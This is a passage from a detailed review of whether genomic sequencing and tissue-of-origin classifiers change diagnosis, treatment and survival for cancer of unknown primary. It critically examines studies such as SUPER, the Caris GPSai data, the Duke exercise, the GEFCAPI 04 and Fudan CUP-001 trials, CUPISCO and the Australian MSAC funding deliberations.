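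SUPER suggests a large part of the reason why a prediction may not change treatment. Doctors had often started treatment while they waited for the results, and in 170 of 331 patients (51%) that treatment already suited the most likely origin. A result that agrees with the doctor doesn't lead to a different drug, but it may still be useful, for example in an application for drug funding.

Management changed for 9% of patients in the first phase of SUPER and 19% in the later phases, when laboratories were testing more genes and returning results sooner. Results were still slow in the 2025 study. Whole-genome and RNA results took a median of 42 days in the first year and 27 in the second, and a patient with a fast-growing cancer can't always wait six weeks to start treatment.

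### Between the diagnosis and the drug

Even when a result points to a new treatment, many patients never receive it. *Impact of whole genome sequencing on the care pathway for patients* (Droogers, Teunissen and colleagues, 2025) describes 54 patients in Rotterdam who had whole-genome sequencing for provisional CUP. The results led to a treatment recommendation for 38, but only 22 started it. The other 16 had died, become too ill or decided against it. Of the 22 who started, 18 had site-specific treatment and four had treatment aimed at a genetic alteration.

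The wait for testing may have left some patients in Rotterdam too ill for treatment. The median time from the first scan that showed metastases to a definitive diagnosis was 86 days, compared with 61 days for earlier patients who had no sequencing. Much of the extra time went on getting a fresh biopsy and sequencing it. Poor health also limited patients' options in SUPER. Of the 51 whose management changed, 15 might have qualified for a clinical trial, but only seven were well enough for a referral.

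Funding rules can also stop a new diagnosis from changing the treatment. In Australia, patients need a diagnosis that names the primary site to get most subsidised cancer drugs. The Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises the government on which tests Medicare should pay for, is considering genomic testing for CUP. According to MSAC's *Genomic testing in cancer of unknown primary (CUP)* (2026), nobody has established that an origin inferred from sequencing is equivalent to one diagnosed under current guidelines, which include histopathology. The committee's advisers have asked whether a diagnosis inferred from sequencing should qualify a patient for those drugs.

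The same rules probably affect how doctors change treatment. In the 2025 Australian study, 31 of the 38 patients who changed treatment moved to the standard treatment for the likely origin and 13 moved to a targeted drug, so at least six did both. Alwin Krämer, a CUP specialist in Heidelberg, told ESMO Daily Reporter that this likely reflects a health system in which doctors need a primary site before they can assign treatment. In a country that paid for drugs by mutation, the same test results might have led to more targeted treatment and fewer changes based on the origin.

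A Dutch study at the same congress looked back over ten years at 512 patients with CUP, about half of whom later received a named primary site. Those patients had immunotherapy more often than the rest (12% against 4%), and targeted drugs more often too (14% against 5%). This fits Krämer's view that naming the primary site gives patients access to more treatments. But patients who live longer also have more time for further tests and treatment, which may explain part of the difference.

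We can also learn little about a test's effect from the number of patients treated after it, because that number leaves out what doctors would have given otherwise. In the Amsterdam series, van Putten and colleagues knew what happened to 59 of the patients whose diagnosis sequencing had settled, and 38 of them (64%) had drug treatment. Among patients without a definite diagnosis, 20 of 26 (77%) did. These figures don't establish that a diagnosis makes treatment less likely, because the groups are small and the hospital had lost track of many patients who went back to other centres.

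Only three of those 20 patients received an empirical CUP regimen. For most of the others, sequencing had hinted at a tumour type or a drug target, and their doctors acted on it. So a prediction can change treatment without changing the official diagnosis.

### Diagnoses that changed at Caris

Caris runs GPSai on every tumour it profiles, so changed diagnoses make up a small share of all cases. Ghani and colleagues report that over eight months of 2024, pathologists flagged 957 discrepancies among 80,308 cases. The diagnosis changed in 704, or 0.88% of all cases and 73.6% of those flagged.

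A doctor with a CUP patient needs the rate for CUP cases alone, which neither percentage gives. Of the 704 changes, 404 were in patients whose doctors had submitted the case as CUP. Caris profiled about 3,850 such cases in that time, so the diagnosis changed in roughly one in ten. The other 300 changes were among about 76,000 patients who already had a named cancer, a rate of 0.4%. A report on the same test over the same months could therefore cite 0.4%, 0.9%, 10% or 74%.

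Nobody knows why the other 253 flagged cases kept their old diagnosis. The doctors may have found no other evidence to support the prediction, in which case keeping the diagnosis was sensible. Or they may have treated the patient for the predicted cancer and never asked Caris to amend the report. Ghani and colleagues say only a case-by-case review could show the reason, so it would be wrong to count all 253 cases as rejected predictions.

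Most of the changed diagnoses, 339 of the 404 CUP cases and 267 of the 300 others, also changed which drugs the patient was eligible for under US drug labels. Immunotherapy drugs such as pembrolizumab accounted for the largest share, because so many of the diagnoses changed to or from non-small cell lung cancer. But Caris had no record of which drugs the patients received. Some doctors may have already suspected the cancer and been giving the drug before the result arrived.

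The Caris survey of doctors who had received a flagged result drew 97 responses. Doctors accepted the prediction in 87 of them, said it had helped with the diagnosis in 86 and said it had changed the treatment plan in 52. In another nine responses, the doctor was unsure or the patient had not come back. Only eight patients became eligible for a trial because of the new diagnosis.

The survey has two serious weaknesses. Only about 10% of the eligible doctors replied, and Caris's own liaison staff collected the answers. Doctors who found the result useless had little reason to take the time to tell a Caris employee. Ghani and colleagues acknowledge that they used a convenience sample and that the results need caution.

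Doctors reported a changed plan for 52 of the 957 flagged results. The true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the doctors who didn't reply changed a plan, to about 95%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but we can't tell from the survey where between them the true share lies.

### Patients who already had a diagnosis

The hospital in Amsterdam also gets a CUPPA prediction for every tumour it sequences, including those with a settled diagnosis. Van Putten and colleagues report that the algorithm improved the diagnosis in 20 of 600 such patients. Most of the 20 had soft tissue sarcomas, where the doctors knew roughly what the cancer was but had the wrong subtype or none. The improved diagnosis affected treatment for 13 patients.

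In six more patients (1%), the doctors replaced the established diagnosis altogether. This immediately affected the treatment of only one of the six, though one might expect a complete revision to matter more than a better subtype. The published account doesn't explain this. Some of the patients may have been between treatments, or both diagnoses may have led to the same drugs.

The 1% in Amsterdam is higher than the 0.4% at Caris, but this doesn't show that CUPPA is better at finding mistakes, because Amsterdam is a referral centre that sees many rare and difficult cancers, which pathologists misdiagnose more often. In both places, the diagnosis stayed the same after the prediction in well over 90% of patients who already had one.

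### Plans that nobody carried out

The highest figure for treatment comes from a hypothetical exercise. *Assessing the utility of molecular diagnostic classification for cancers of unknown primary* (Moore, Blobe and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a prediction would influence oncologists at Duke University in North Carolina. The prediction came from Tumor Origin, a classifier made by the US company Tempus that uses gene activity to choose among 68 cancer types.

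The researchers drew 336 records at random from patients whose own doctors had ordered the test. Two oncologists read each record separately, with the pathology, the clinic notes and the results of a 648-gene panel. They first decided whether the patient really had CUP and judged that 47 (14%) did not, close to the 11% that the French national board turned away. For the remaining 289, each oncologist wrote a treatment plan, then looked at the prediction and said whether it would change the plan. A third oncologist settled disagreements. The prediction would have changed the plan for 235 patients (81%).

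That figure depends on a broad definition of change. Oncologists could leave the first plan blank if they felt they had too little information, and all of these cases counted as changes. The published totals imply that 67 patients had no initial plan. The plan changed for 168 (76%) of the 222 patients who had one.

An oncologist who wanted another test before deciding could also count. Moore and colleagues break down the answers by review, of which there were 414. (They used both reviews where the first two oncologists agreed, and only the deciding review where they did not.)

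| After seeing the prediction, the oncologist ... | Reviews | Counted as a change |
|---|---|---|
| changed an existing plan without needing more tests | 135 | Yes |
| chose a plan for the first time without needing more tests | 28 | Yes |
| wanted more tests, but would change treatment whatever they showed | 62 | Yes |
| wanted more tests, and would change treatment only if they supported it | 125 | Yes |
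| kept the same treatment | 64 | No |

By this count, 85% of reviews led to a change. Without the 125 that depended on a further test, the share is 54%. In 135 of 339 reviews (40%), an oncologist who had already chosen a treatment dropped or adjusted it because of the prediction, with no more tests. All three figures come from the same forms.

Many of the changes were also modest. In 87 of the 135 reviews where an existing plan changed, the oncologist swapped one chemotherapy regimen for another. The drugs they added most often were gemcitabine and cisplatin, which fits the classifier's most common prediction, bile duct cancer. But doctors also use gemcitabine with a platinum drug as empirical chemotherapy, when they don't know where a cancer began, so some of these patients would have ended up with a combination that another oncologist might have chosen without a prediction.

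The share of treatment plans that changed ranged from 73% to 97%, depending on which oncologist reviewed the cases. In 178 cases the first two reviewers agreed that the patient had CUP, but in 53 of these (30%) they disagreed about whether the prediction would change the treatment. A tumour board with different members might have produced a noticeably different overall share.

Because the plans in the Duke exercise were hypothetical, the same oncologist could judge the same record twice with only the prediction added. In a clinic, weeks may pass between the first plan and the result, during which the patient may get worse or another scan may come back. The exercise ruled out such changes, so it is good evidence that a prediction affects how oncologists think.

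The study by Moore and colleagues is much weaker evidence about what treatment patients would receive, and they call the recommendations theoretical. The reviewers never met the patients, and they didn't have to get an insurer to approve a drug or ask patients whether they wanted it. They could also decline to choose a treatment, which a doctor in a clinic can't do for long. No comparison group read the records twice without a prediction, so some plans might have changed on a second reading anyway. Tempus funded the work, and the oncologists received payment for their reviews.

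In *Clinical utility of gene-expression profiling for tumor-site origin*, Nystrom, Hornberger and colleagues (2012) asked US doctors about 107 of their own patients for whom they had ordered Pathwork, an early gene-activity test, in 2009. The doctors changed their working diagnosis in 50% of patients, their chemotherapy recommendation in 54% and some part of the management in 65%.

Management changed more often than diagnosis. In 17 patients, the doctors kept their working diagnosis but still changed the plan, perhaps because the test made them confident enough to act on it. "Management" was also a broad category that included radiotherapy, new investigations and 14 extra recommendations for hospice care. Some of those hospice recommendations may have followed from the patient's decline rather than from the test.

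The doctors in that study already knew the test result when they filled in their "before" answers from records and memory. The company that sold the test sponsored the work, and the analysis included only 65 of the 316 doctors invited. The Caris survey 12 years later had much the same weaknesses. SUPER's doctors filled in one questionnaire before they received the results and another afterwards, which makes their answers more trustworthy. They reported far fewer changes.

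### A change can be a mistake

A prediction can lead a team to correct a wrong diagnosis, abandon a right one, or replace one wrong diagnosis with another. A count of changes includes all three. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier leads to 50 changed diagnoses, of which 30 are corrections, 12 are new errors and eight replace one error with another. The count would be 50, but only 18 more patients would have the right diagnosis than before.

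No study of CUP can supply those numbers, because the true origin is so rarely found. In the Duke exercise, the predictions had an average score of 77%, and a quarter of them scored 61% or less. If the scores were well calibrated, nearly one prediction in four would have named the wrong cancer type, although some of those errors would be between similar cancers with similar treatments. Yet in 207 of the 211 reviews where the oncologist chose a treatment straight away, the oncologist followed the guidelines for a specific organ.

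In 90% of reviews, the reviewers agreed that the prediction had made them more confident of choosing the most appropriate treatment. A convincing but wrong prediction would have raised their confidence just as much.

A changed diagnosis at Caris is probably safer, because the company usually wants supporting evidence before it amends a report, but the stakes for individual patients are still high. Nine patients lost their eligibility for dabrafenib with trametinib, a drug pair that targets BRAF mutations, when GPSai led to a new diagnosis of colorectal cancer. This spared them a treatment that was unlikely to work, unless the new diagnosis was wrong, in which case the treatment might have helped. The count of changed diagnoses includes all nine patients whether or not their new diagnosis was right.

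Some measures of improvement are circular. Nystrom and colleagues report that the share of patients whose recommended chemotherapy matched the guidelines rose from 42% to 65% after the Pathwork result. But they judged both the old and the new regimen against the guidelines for the final diagnosis, which the test had often changed. This measure would count a bowel cancer patient's care as improved if a wrong prediction led the doctor to change the diagnosis to breast cancer and replace the correct bowel regimen with a breast cancer regimen.

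The Rotterdam study has a milder version of the same problem. Droogers and colleagues found a primary in 76% of patients who had sequencing and only 16% of 105 earlier patients who had not. Much of this large difference is probably real. But they treated a CUPPA score above 0.8 as decisive, so for 19 of the 54 patients, the evidence that the test had succeeded was the test's own result.

MSAC's advisers won't judge the test's accuracy against the ordinary work-up, because the work-up resolves only about 20% of CUP cases. They want direct evidence that patients who have the test end up healthier, and they list misclassification, particularly of rare cancers, among the possible harms to measure. That is a sensible standard for spending public money. Evidence that a test changes treatment plans is still useful, though it can't prove benefit, because a test could hardly help anyone through treatment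 without changing any plans.

### Sequencing or the classifier?

Sequencing may change a patient's treatment without the classifier playing any part. The sequencing report also lists mutations, and one of these may suggest a drug or be typical of a single cancer. In SUPER, only 17 of the 51 changes in management were based on the likely origin. Even those 17 can't all be attributed to a classifier, because the board could also infer the origin from the mutations.

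Comparing whole-genome sequencing with gene panels doesn't isolate the classifier's effect either. In SUPER-NEXT, the full test helped pathologists settle on one site in 64% of cases, compared with 38% (17 of 45) for patients who had only a panel. But the full test covered far more DNA, added RNA and included CUPPA. MSAC notes that no such algorithm is used with panels in Australia. The patients also differed, since those with poorer samples were more likely to get only the panel. The same doubts apply to the gap between 61% and 43% in the 2025 study.

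Rebello, Posner and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Whole genome sequencing improves tissue-of-origin diagnosis and treatment options for cancer* by running both kinds of test on the same tumours. Droogers and colleagues cite an early version of this work, in which the panel gave some insight into the diagnosis in 33% of 58 cases and whole-genome and RNA sequencing did so in 54%. Part of the gain came from patterns that a specialist can read without a classifier, such as tobacco damage. A panel can miss these patterns because it finds too few mutations.

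MSAC reports that, in the final version of the study, sequencing with CUPPA helped identify the cancer's origin in 71% of otherwise undiagnosed cases. The 17-point difference between 54% and 71% is at best a rough guess at CUPPA's contribution, because the figures come from different versions of the study and may not cover the same patients.

The credit the classifier gets also depends on the rules for counting. The Melbourne rule in *Pathologist-initiated whole genome and transcriptome sequencing demonstrates diagnostic utility* required other evidence besides CUPPA's prediction, so a prediction alone could never count as a success. In Amsterdam, 60 of the 77 CUP cases that the doctors solved had a confident prediction. Some of those tumours must also have had mutations that would have led a good molecular pathologist to the same answer.

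The Duke exercise comes closest to separating the effect of the prediction from that of the gene panel, because the oncologists had the panel results before they wrote their first plan. Any later changes to the plan were a response to the prediction. Moore and colleagues point out that a few mutations are specific enough to make a classifier unnecessary. Their reviewers excluded patients whose panel results already settled the diagnosis, so the exercise measured what the classifier added for the remaining patients.

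A hospital could do the same with patients still waiting for treatment. The board would discuss the full sequencing report with the classifier's score removed, write down a diagnosis and a plan, and only then see the score. This would take a few extra minutes per patient, and the hospital could later check which of the plans the patients received.

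## Do patients do better when treatment follows the predicted origin?

Nobody has yet shown that patients live longer when treatment follows the predicted origin. Three randomised trials have compared treatment guided by an origin classifier with empirical chemotherapy, and the first two found no benefit. In the third, the median time before the cancer progressed was three months longer with guided treatment. Patients in that group also lived longer, but the difference could have been due to chance. Studies without randomisation report larger benefits, but their comparisons tend to be biased in favour of patients whose treatment matched the predicted origin.

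### The three trials

In all three trials, the patients had not yet had treatment for their cancer, and the classifier used gene activity in a tumour sample.

*Randomized Phase II Trial Comparing Site-Specific Treatment Based on Gene Expression Profiling* (Hayashi, Kurata and colleagues, 2019) reports the first trial in Japan. The researchers randomised 130 patients with enough tissue to either the standard treatment for the predicted site or carboplatin with paclitaxel, and analysed results for 101 of them. After a year, 44.0% of the site-specific group and 54.9% of the carboplatin and paclitaxel group were alive. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Site-specific treatment could plausibly change one-year survival by anywhere from a 30-percentage-point decrease to an 8-point increase.

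GEFCAPI 04, a larger European trial, recruited 243 patients between 2012 and 2018. The ASCO Post's *Tailored treatment vs empiric chemotherapy for cancer of an unknown primary* reports that 222 had a commercial test called CancerTYPE ID and 21 had another, Tissue of Origin. One group received cisplatin with gemcitabine whatever the test predicted. In the other group, doctors were supposed to tailor treatment to the prediction, and did so for 91 of 123 patients (74%). The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time patients lived without their cancer getting worse, which was about five months in both groups.

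*Site-specific therapy guided by a 90-gene expression assay versus empirical chemotherapy* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the third trial, Fudan CUP-001, which randomised 182 patients at one cancer centre in Shanghai between 2017 and 2021. Progression-free survival was 9.6 months in the guided group and 6.6 months in the chemotherapy group. The hazard ratio was 0.68, so at any given time, patients in the guided group were getting worse or dying at about 68% of the rate in the chemotherapy group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 0.93, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Severe side effects were about equally common in the two groups. Public and charitable programmes funded the trial, but two of the researchers had posts at Canhelp Genomics, which makes the test.

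| Trial | Patients (guided v chemotherapy) | Most common predictions | Median progression-free survival, months (guided v chemotherapy) | Median survival, months (guided v chemotherapy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2019 | 50 v 51 | Pancreas 21%, stomach 21%, lymphoma 20% | 5.1 v 4.8 | 9.8 v 12.5 |
| GEFCAPI 04, 2019 | 123 v 120 | Pancreas or bile ducts 19%, squamous 11%, kidney 8%, lung 8% | 4.6 v 5.3 | 10.7 v 10.0 |
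| Fudan CUP-001, 2024 | 91 v 91 | Stomach or oesophagus 15%, lung 13%, ovary 12%, cervix 12%, breast 10% | 9.6 v 6.6 | 28.2 v 19.0 |

(Some later accounts of GEFCAPI 04, including The ASCO Post's, give the two groups' medians the other way round. The differences are small enough to be chance in either direction.)

Median survival in Shanghai was nine months longer with guided treatment. The ASCO Post's *Previously Untreated Cancer of Unknown Primary* gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.74, but the confidence interval, from 0.52 to 1.06, is compatible with guided treatment nearly halving the death rate or slightly raising it.

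### Why the results may differ

Karim Fizazi, who presented GEFCAPI 04, told Medicom that many of its patients had pancreatic, biliary or other cancers that are very hard to treat, so knowing where the cancer began did not lead to a much better drug. In the Japanese trial, too, pancreatic and stomach cancers made up about two fifths of the predictions. The Shanghai trial had fewer pancreatic and bile duct cancers.

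For some sites, the guided treatment was also much the same as the empirical one. A GEFCAPI patient with a predicted bile duct cancer might have received gemcitabine with cisplatin in either group. In Shanghai, one in eight guided patients was predicted to have ovarian cancer, which doctors usually treat with a platinum drug and a taxane, so the overlap may have limited the benefit there too.

By the time of the Shanghai trial, doctors had more immunotherapy and targeted drugs available. *Metastatic squamous cell carcinoma of unknown primary*, a case report with a literature review, reports that 45% of the guided group and 26% of the chemotherapy group received such drugs. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from drugs that would have helped even if the predicted site was wrong. The biggest difference was among 40 patients with squamous cancers, who went 17.2 months without progression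 in the guided group and 4.7 months in the chemotherapy group. Immunotherapy works against squamous cancers from several organs, which may explain part of that gap, though 40 patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

Patients who had empirical chemotherapy in Shanghai survived for a median of 19 months, nearly twice as long as those in GEFCAPI 04. The Shanghai patients must have been fitter, had slower-growing cancers, or received better treatment after the trial's first regimen stopped working. A benefit in such patients may not carry over to a clinic where the typical patient lives for less than a year.

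A fifth of the predictions in the Japanese study were lymphoma, which is surprising because pathologists normally rule out lymphoma before they diagnose cancer of unknown primary (CUP). Some of these samples may have come from lymph nodes and contained many normal immune cells, which would have misled the classifier.

Even an accurate test would have a diluted effect in a trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers assign 100 patients to guided treatment and 80 receive it. For 40 of those 80, the recommended drugs differ meaningfully from empirical chemotherapy. If the prediction is right for 32 of the 40, those patients can benefit, while the other eight get drugs for the wrong cancer. If each of the 32 lived six months longer and the eight lost nothing, average survival across all 100 patients would rise by less than two months. A trial of 200 or 300 patients could easily fail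 to detect a difference that small.

The Shanghai trial had this problem too. *A randomized phase III trial of site specific therapy*, a conference abstract, reports that 26.4% of the guided group received a standard chemotherapy regimen for CUP. The ASCO Post explains that patients received empirical treatment if the test did not predict an origin. The trial still found a benefit after counting these patients in the guided group, which makes its result somewhat more convincing.

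The Japanese trial was designed to compare survival at one year, and the other two to compare progression-free survival. Progression-free survival gives an answer sooner, and later treatments do not affect it. But it depends on doctors judging when a cancer has grown, and the doctors in the Shanghai trial knew which treatment each patient received.

In GEFCAPI 04, the hazard ratio was 0.80 in favour of guided treatment when the patients' own hospitals judged progression, and 0.95 when central reviewers did. Neither result was statistically significant. The gap could be chance, but it's also what one would expect if some doctors' hopes for the guided treatment influenced their judgement.

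The trials may also disagree less than they seem to. *Cancer of unknown primary: the hunt for its elusive tissue-of-origin* (Spurgeon, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) gives confidence intervals for the progression-free survival hazard ratio of 0.59 to 1.33 in the Japanese trial and 0.72 to 1.25 in GEFCAPI 04. A true hazard ratio of 0.8 would fit both intervals and the Shanghai result. Guided treatment could therefore have a modest benefit that only one of the trials happened to detect.

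### A prediction can be informative without being useful

In the Japanese trial, patients whose predicted cancers usually respond well to treatment lived for a median of 16.7 months, compared with 10.6 months for the rest. The ASCO Post's *Standard Site-Specific Therapy Based on Gene-Expression Profiling vs Empirical Chemotherapy* lists 30 patients in the first group, with predictions such as bowel, breast and kidney cancer, and 71 in the second, with predictions such as pancreatic and liver cancer. The difference in survival could have been due to chance, but the first group also lived longer before their cancer progressed.

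That is evidence that the predictions carry information about how a patient will fare, but it doesn't show that acting on them helps, because the comparison is between types of cancer and combines both treatment groups. Spurgeon and colleagues cite an earlier trial that shows the distinction more clearly. All 46 patients in its analysis received the same three drugs, including a platinum drug and a taxane, and nobody used the prediction to choose the treatment. Median survival was 17.8 months for patients whose predicted cancer normally responds to platinum-based chemotherapy and 8.3 months for the others.

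Spurgeon and colleagues infer that finding the patients with treatable cancers could still be worthwhile, and compare CUP to lung cancer before doctors knew about EGFR mutations. Drugs that block EGFR seemed to do little in unselected patients until researchers found that the mutation predicted who would respond. The analogy is reasonable, but researchers then tested the lung cancer drugs in patients with the mutation, and no trial has yet done the equivalent for patients with CUP whose predicted cancer is, for example, kidney cancer.

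### What has followed the Shanghai trial

The Shanghai team claims in *Advancements in Diagnostics and Therapeutics for Cancer of Unknown Primary* that its trial establishes site-specific first-line treatment "as a cornerstone in improving patient prognosis for CUP". Spurgeon and colleagues think that changing practice will probably still take a large trial at several centres. Their more cautious view seems right, because only one hospital ran the trial and the survival result was inconclusive.

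*Multimodal parameters for the diagnosis of putative primaries*, published in April 2026, is a new analysis of 130 of the patients in the Fudan CUP-001 trial, so it may help to explain that trial's result but can't replicate it. *Bridging the gap*, a review from January 2026, discusses no randomised trial of a classifier more recent than Fudan CUP-001.

In *Site-Specific and Targeted Therapy Based on Molecular Profiling by Next-Generation Sequencing* (2020), the Japanese group of Hayashi, Takiguchi and colleagues treated patients for the predicted site and, where possible, added a drug aimed at a mutation. *Bridging the gap* reports a median survival of 13.7 months, compared with 9.8 months for guided treatment in the group's earlier trial, but the 2020 study had no comparison group. In the example the review gives, only four patients, who had predicted lung cancer and an EGFR mutation, received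 the matching drug.

### When treatment happened to match the prediction

Other researchers have looked back at patients whose doctors chose treatment without seeing a prediction. They ran a classifier on the stored data and compared patients whose treatment matched the predicted site with those whose treatment did not.

Moon and colleagues compared 158 patients in Boston according to whether their first treatment matched the origin predicted by OncoNPC, a gene-panel classifier. After adjustment for known differences between the groups, patients whose treatment matched died at about a third the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.35). Tian and colleagues made the same comparison in 391 Chinese patients using TORCH, which makes predictions from images of cells in fluid. Median survival was 27 months with matching treatment and 17 months without.

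A hazard ratio of 0.35 would be extraordinary for a new cancer drug. None of the randomised trials found an effect close to that size, which suggests that the groups behind the 0.35 figure differed in more than their treatment.

How typical the tumour was probably explains part of the difference in survival. A doctor who gave a bowel cancer regimen without using a classifier presumably had reason to suspect the bowel. If OncoNPC then predicted bowel cancer too, the tumour probably still looked and behaved much like an ordinary bowel cancer. Tumours that both the doctor and the classifier misidentify may be more disordered and aggressive, and those patients would die sooner whatever treatment they had. Moon and colleagues raise this possibility, and also found that patients with less certain predictions were less likely to have had matching treatment.

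A patient's fitness could have a similar effect. A frail patient may get a gentle regimen, or no chemotherapy, even if the doctor correctly suspects the origin. That treatment might not count as a match, and the patient is likely to die early because of frailty. The adjustments Tian and colleagues list include age, sex, predicted type and number of metastatic sites, but not fitness before treatment.

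Some evidence suggests that matching treatment to the predicted origin has a real effect. Among 310 of the Chinese patients who had chemotherapy or targeted drugs, tumours shrank in 35% of those whose treatment matched and 15% of the rest. Frailty is a less plausible explanation for this difference than for a difference in survival. But the difference could also arise because more typical tumours respond better to most drugs.

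Moon and colleagues took two useful precautions against bias. They left out everyone who had empirical treatment, because such patients are often harder to treat to begin with. Earlier work on EPICUP, the methylation test, had compared 31 patients who had site-specific treatment with patients who had empirical chemotherapy. Moon and colleagues also accounted for the fact that patients had to survive until sequencing to be included. They found no benefit in patients with predicted lung cancer, one of the groups in which the choice of drug ought to matter most, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could remain.

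### Living long enough to get an answer

Comparisons between patients with and without a named site have another bias. Patients who die in the first few weeks rarely have a site named, because doctors have too little time to find one.

Suppose 100 patients all have the same treatment, and finding the site where their cancer began has no effect on survival. In the first two months, 30 die before their results arrive. The other 70 have a median survival of 12 months, and 40 of them, picked at random, get a named site. Median survival in the named group is 12 months. The unnamed group contains the other 30 survivors and all 30 early deaths, so its median is about two months. The test appears to add ten months to median survival even though it had no effect. Researchers can avoid this error by counting survival from the day the result was due, and only for patients still alive on that day.

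The Dutch study of 512 patients presented in December 2025 is open to this bias. ESMO Daily Reporter gives a median survival of 531 days for the 257 patients who were later assigned a primary site, and 355 days for the 255 who were not. Despite the gap of nearly six months, the p-value was 0.326, so a difference of this kind would often arise by chance. (Two groups can have quite different medians even though their survival over the whole period is similar.)

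Krämer interprets the result differently. He would have expected patients with more clues to their cancer's origin to do worse, because they often had more advanced disease, and he attributes their better outcomes to better access to new drugs. But patients had to live long enough to be assigned a site of origin, which would also make this group's outcomes look better, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

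The Rotterdam study avoids part of the problem by comparing its sequenced patients with earlier ones who had no sequencing. *Impact of whole genome sequencing on the care pathway* reports a median survival of 11 months with sequencing and 9 without, and one-year survival of 44% and 41%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The sequenced patients had to be fit enough for a fresh biopsy and alive when the molecular tumour board discussed them, which should have raised their survival figures. They also had the benefit of newer drugs.

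More patients started drug treatment in the sequenced group than in the earlier group (59% against 37%), but survival did not clearly improve. Among patients who had drug treatment, one-year survival was 59% in the sequenced group and 62% in the earlier group.

After the researchers adjusted for whether patients had drug treatment, among other factors, the hazard ratio for death was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.40. Adjusting for treatment makes the result harder to interpret, because getting more patients onto treatment is one of the main ways sequencing could help them, and the adjustment removes that effect. With only 54 sequenced patients, the result is consistent with either a substantial benefit or none.

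### Does the mutation matter more than the site?

Some oncologists think the search for the origin has become a distraction. If a tumour has a mutation that a drug can target, they would rather give the drug than spend weeks working out where the tumour began.

Tumour boards' best evidence is CUPISCO, which *Molecularly guided therapy versus chemotherapy after disease control* (2024) describes as a randomised phase II trial at 159 sites in 34 countries. All patients first had three cycles of platinum-based chemotherapy. The researchers then randomised those whose cancer was under control either to continue chemotherapy or to switch to treatment chosen from their tumour's genomic profile. *Bridging the gap* reports a median progression-free survival after randomisation of 6.1 months with guided treatment and 4.4 months with chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.72).

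In CUPISCO, 73% of the guided group had no mutation to target and received chemotherapy with atezolizumab, an immunotherapy drug. The main result therefore combines the effects of targeted drugs in about a quarter of the group with those of added immunotherapy in most of the rest, so it doesn't by itself show that targeted drugs work in CUP, although it is often cited as proof. Patients with a targetable alteration seem to have done better than the group as a whole, with a median of 8.1 months on guided treatment. The trial also excluded patients whose cancer grew during the first three cycles, who probably most needed a different treatment.

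CUPISCO shows that treatment chosen by mutation can delay progression in some patients even when doctors have not identified the primary tumour. It did not compare this approach with treatment chosen by site of origin, so it does not show that the primary is irrelevant.

Spurgeon and colleagues give an example of why the site of origin can still matter. Vemurafenib blocks the protein made by the mutated BRAF gene. In a trial across several cancers, mostly with the V600E mutation, the drug shrank 42% of non-small cell lung cancers, 12% of bile duct cancers and none of the bowel cancers. A board that knew only the mutation would have expected similar results in all three.

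Advocates of classifying tumours by their mutations also say the present system can harm patients by tying drugs too closely to organs. US regulators approved olaparib for ovarian cancer in 2014, but not for breast cancer until 2018, and later still for pancreatic and prostate cancer. By one estimate, 300,000 people with the last three cancers died while waiting for a drug that might have helped them. The advocates see this as a reason to change the rules rather than to look harder for primary tumours.

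Until the rules change, though, a patient needs a named site to get many of these drugs. In mid-2025, according to Spurgeon and colleagues, entrectinib and larotrectinib were the only targeted drugs approved for CUP in the UK, and no immunotherapy was available for it in England. Laboratories there mostly chose which mutations to test for based on the site, so a patient without a named site could also miss the test that would reveal a treatable mutation. A prediction that the funder accepted could help such a patient even if the biology of the site hardly mattered.

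Naming the cancer's origin may also help patients even when it doesn't lead to a new drug. About 40% of people with CUP report feelings of hopelessness, and many find the diagnosis hard to understand. A named cancer can be easier to explain and can give patients access to support services. The trials' main results don't measure these benefits. But if the name is wrong, it gives the patient false certainty.

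### What guidelines recommend and what Australia may fund

ESMO encourages sequencing but does not endorse classifiers. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that its sequencing recommendations now include CUP, so that doctors can look for treatable mutations. ESMO's 2023 guideline also has algorithms that use stains and molecular findings to recognise CUP that resembles bowel, lung or kidney cancer. A pathologist can follow these algorithms by looking for particular proteins and mutations, without a model's score.

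Spurgeon and colleagues state that no classifier is approved for clinical use because there is too little robust evidence from prospective studies. That can't be true of every country if the Shanghai team is right to describe its 90-gene test as approved, but the same concern about evidence appears throughout the guidelines. Raghav writes that clinical guidelines advise against routine origin profiling in CUP, which fits the results of two negative trials and one positive trial from a single centre. Spurgeon and colleagues cite a guideline from NICE, which advises the NHS in England, but it dates from 2010, long before any of the three trials reported.

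Australia's funding application goes further than ESMO's recommendations because its main purpose is to find the origin. MSAC's *Genomic testing in cancer of unknown primary (CUP) and diagnostically challenging cancers* sets out a request for Medicare to pay for genomic testing when scans, pathology and a second pathologist's opinion have all failed to find the primary. Patients with good enough samples would have whole-genome and RNA sequencing, and the others would have a gene panel. Australia recorded 2,353 new cases of CUP in 2021, though not all of those patients would be well enough for testing or have enough tissue.

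The applicants argue mainly that whole-genome and RNA sequencing would give more patients access to treatment. In an Australian study, 71% of patients would have qualified for a standard site-specific treatment after this sequencing, compared with 42% after a gene panel. The applicants add that regional hospitals could send samples to central laboratories and discuss results with specialists by video, which would help because cancer of unknown primary is more common in remote areas.

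These figures count the treatments patients could have had, not how long they lived. The application also overstates its case by presenting CUPISCO's 6.1 and 4.4 months as results for patients with treatable mutations. They are the results for everyone randomised, and most patients in the guided group had no such mutation. This matters for a funding decision because part of the apparent benefit of testing may come from immunotherapy that doctors could have given without testing.

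### When is a prediction worth acting on?

A board can't wait for better trials, and the value of a prediction varies a great deal between patients. If the drugs for the predicted site are much the same as those in empirical chemotherapy, the prediction has little effect on treatment and the board need not debate it for long.

Kidney cancer is at the other extreme. Spurgeon and colleagues report that it may account for 6 to 9% of CUP, and that the usual chemotherapy typically does nothing for it, whereas immunotherapy and drugs that block tumour growth signals can work well. Da, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, describe a man of 62 with cancer in a lymph node above his collarbone. Empirical chemotherapy had little effect and made him ill. Stains and the 90-gene test used in Shanghai then both pointed to the kidney after a second biopsy, and his doctors switched him to lenvatinib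 with camrelizumab, an immunotherapy drug. Testing for kidney markers earlier might have spared him the chemotherapy, even without a classifier.

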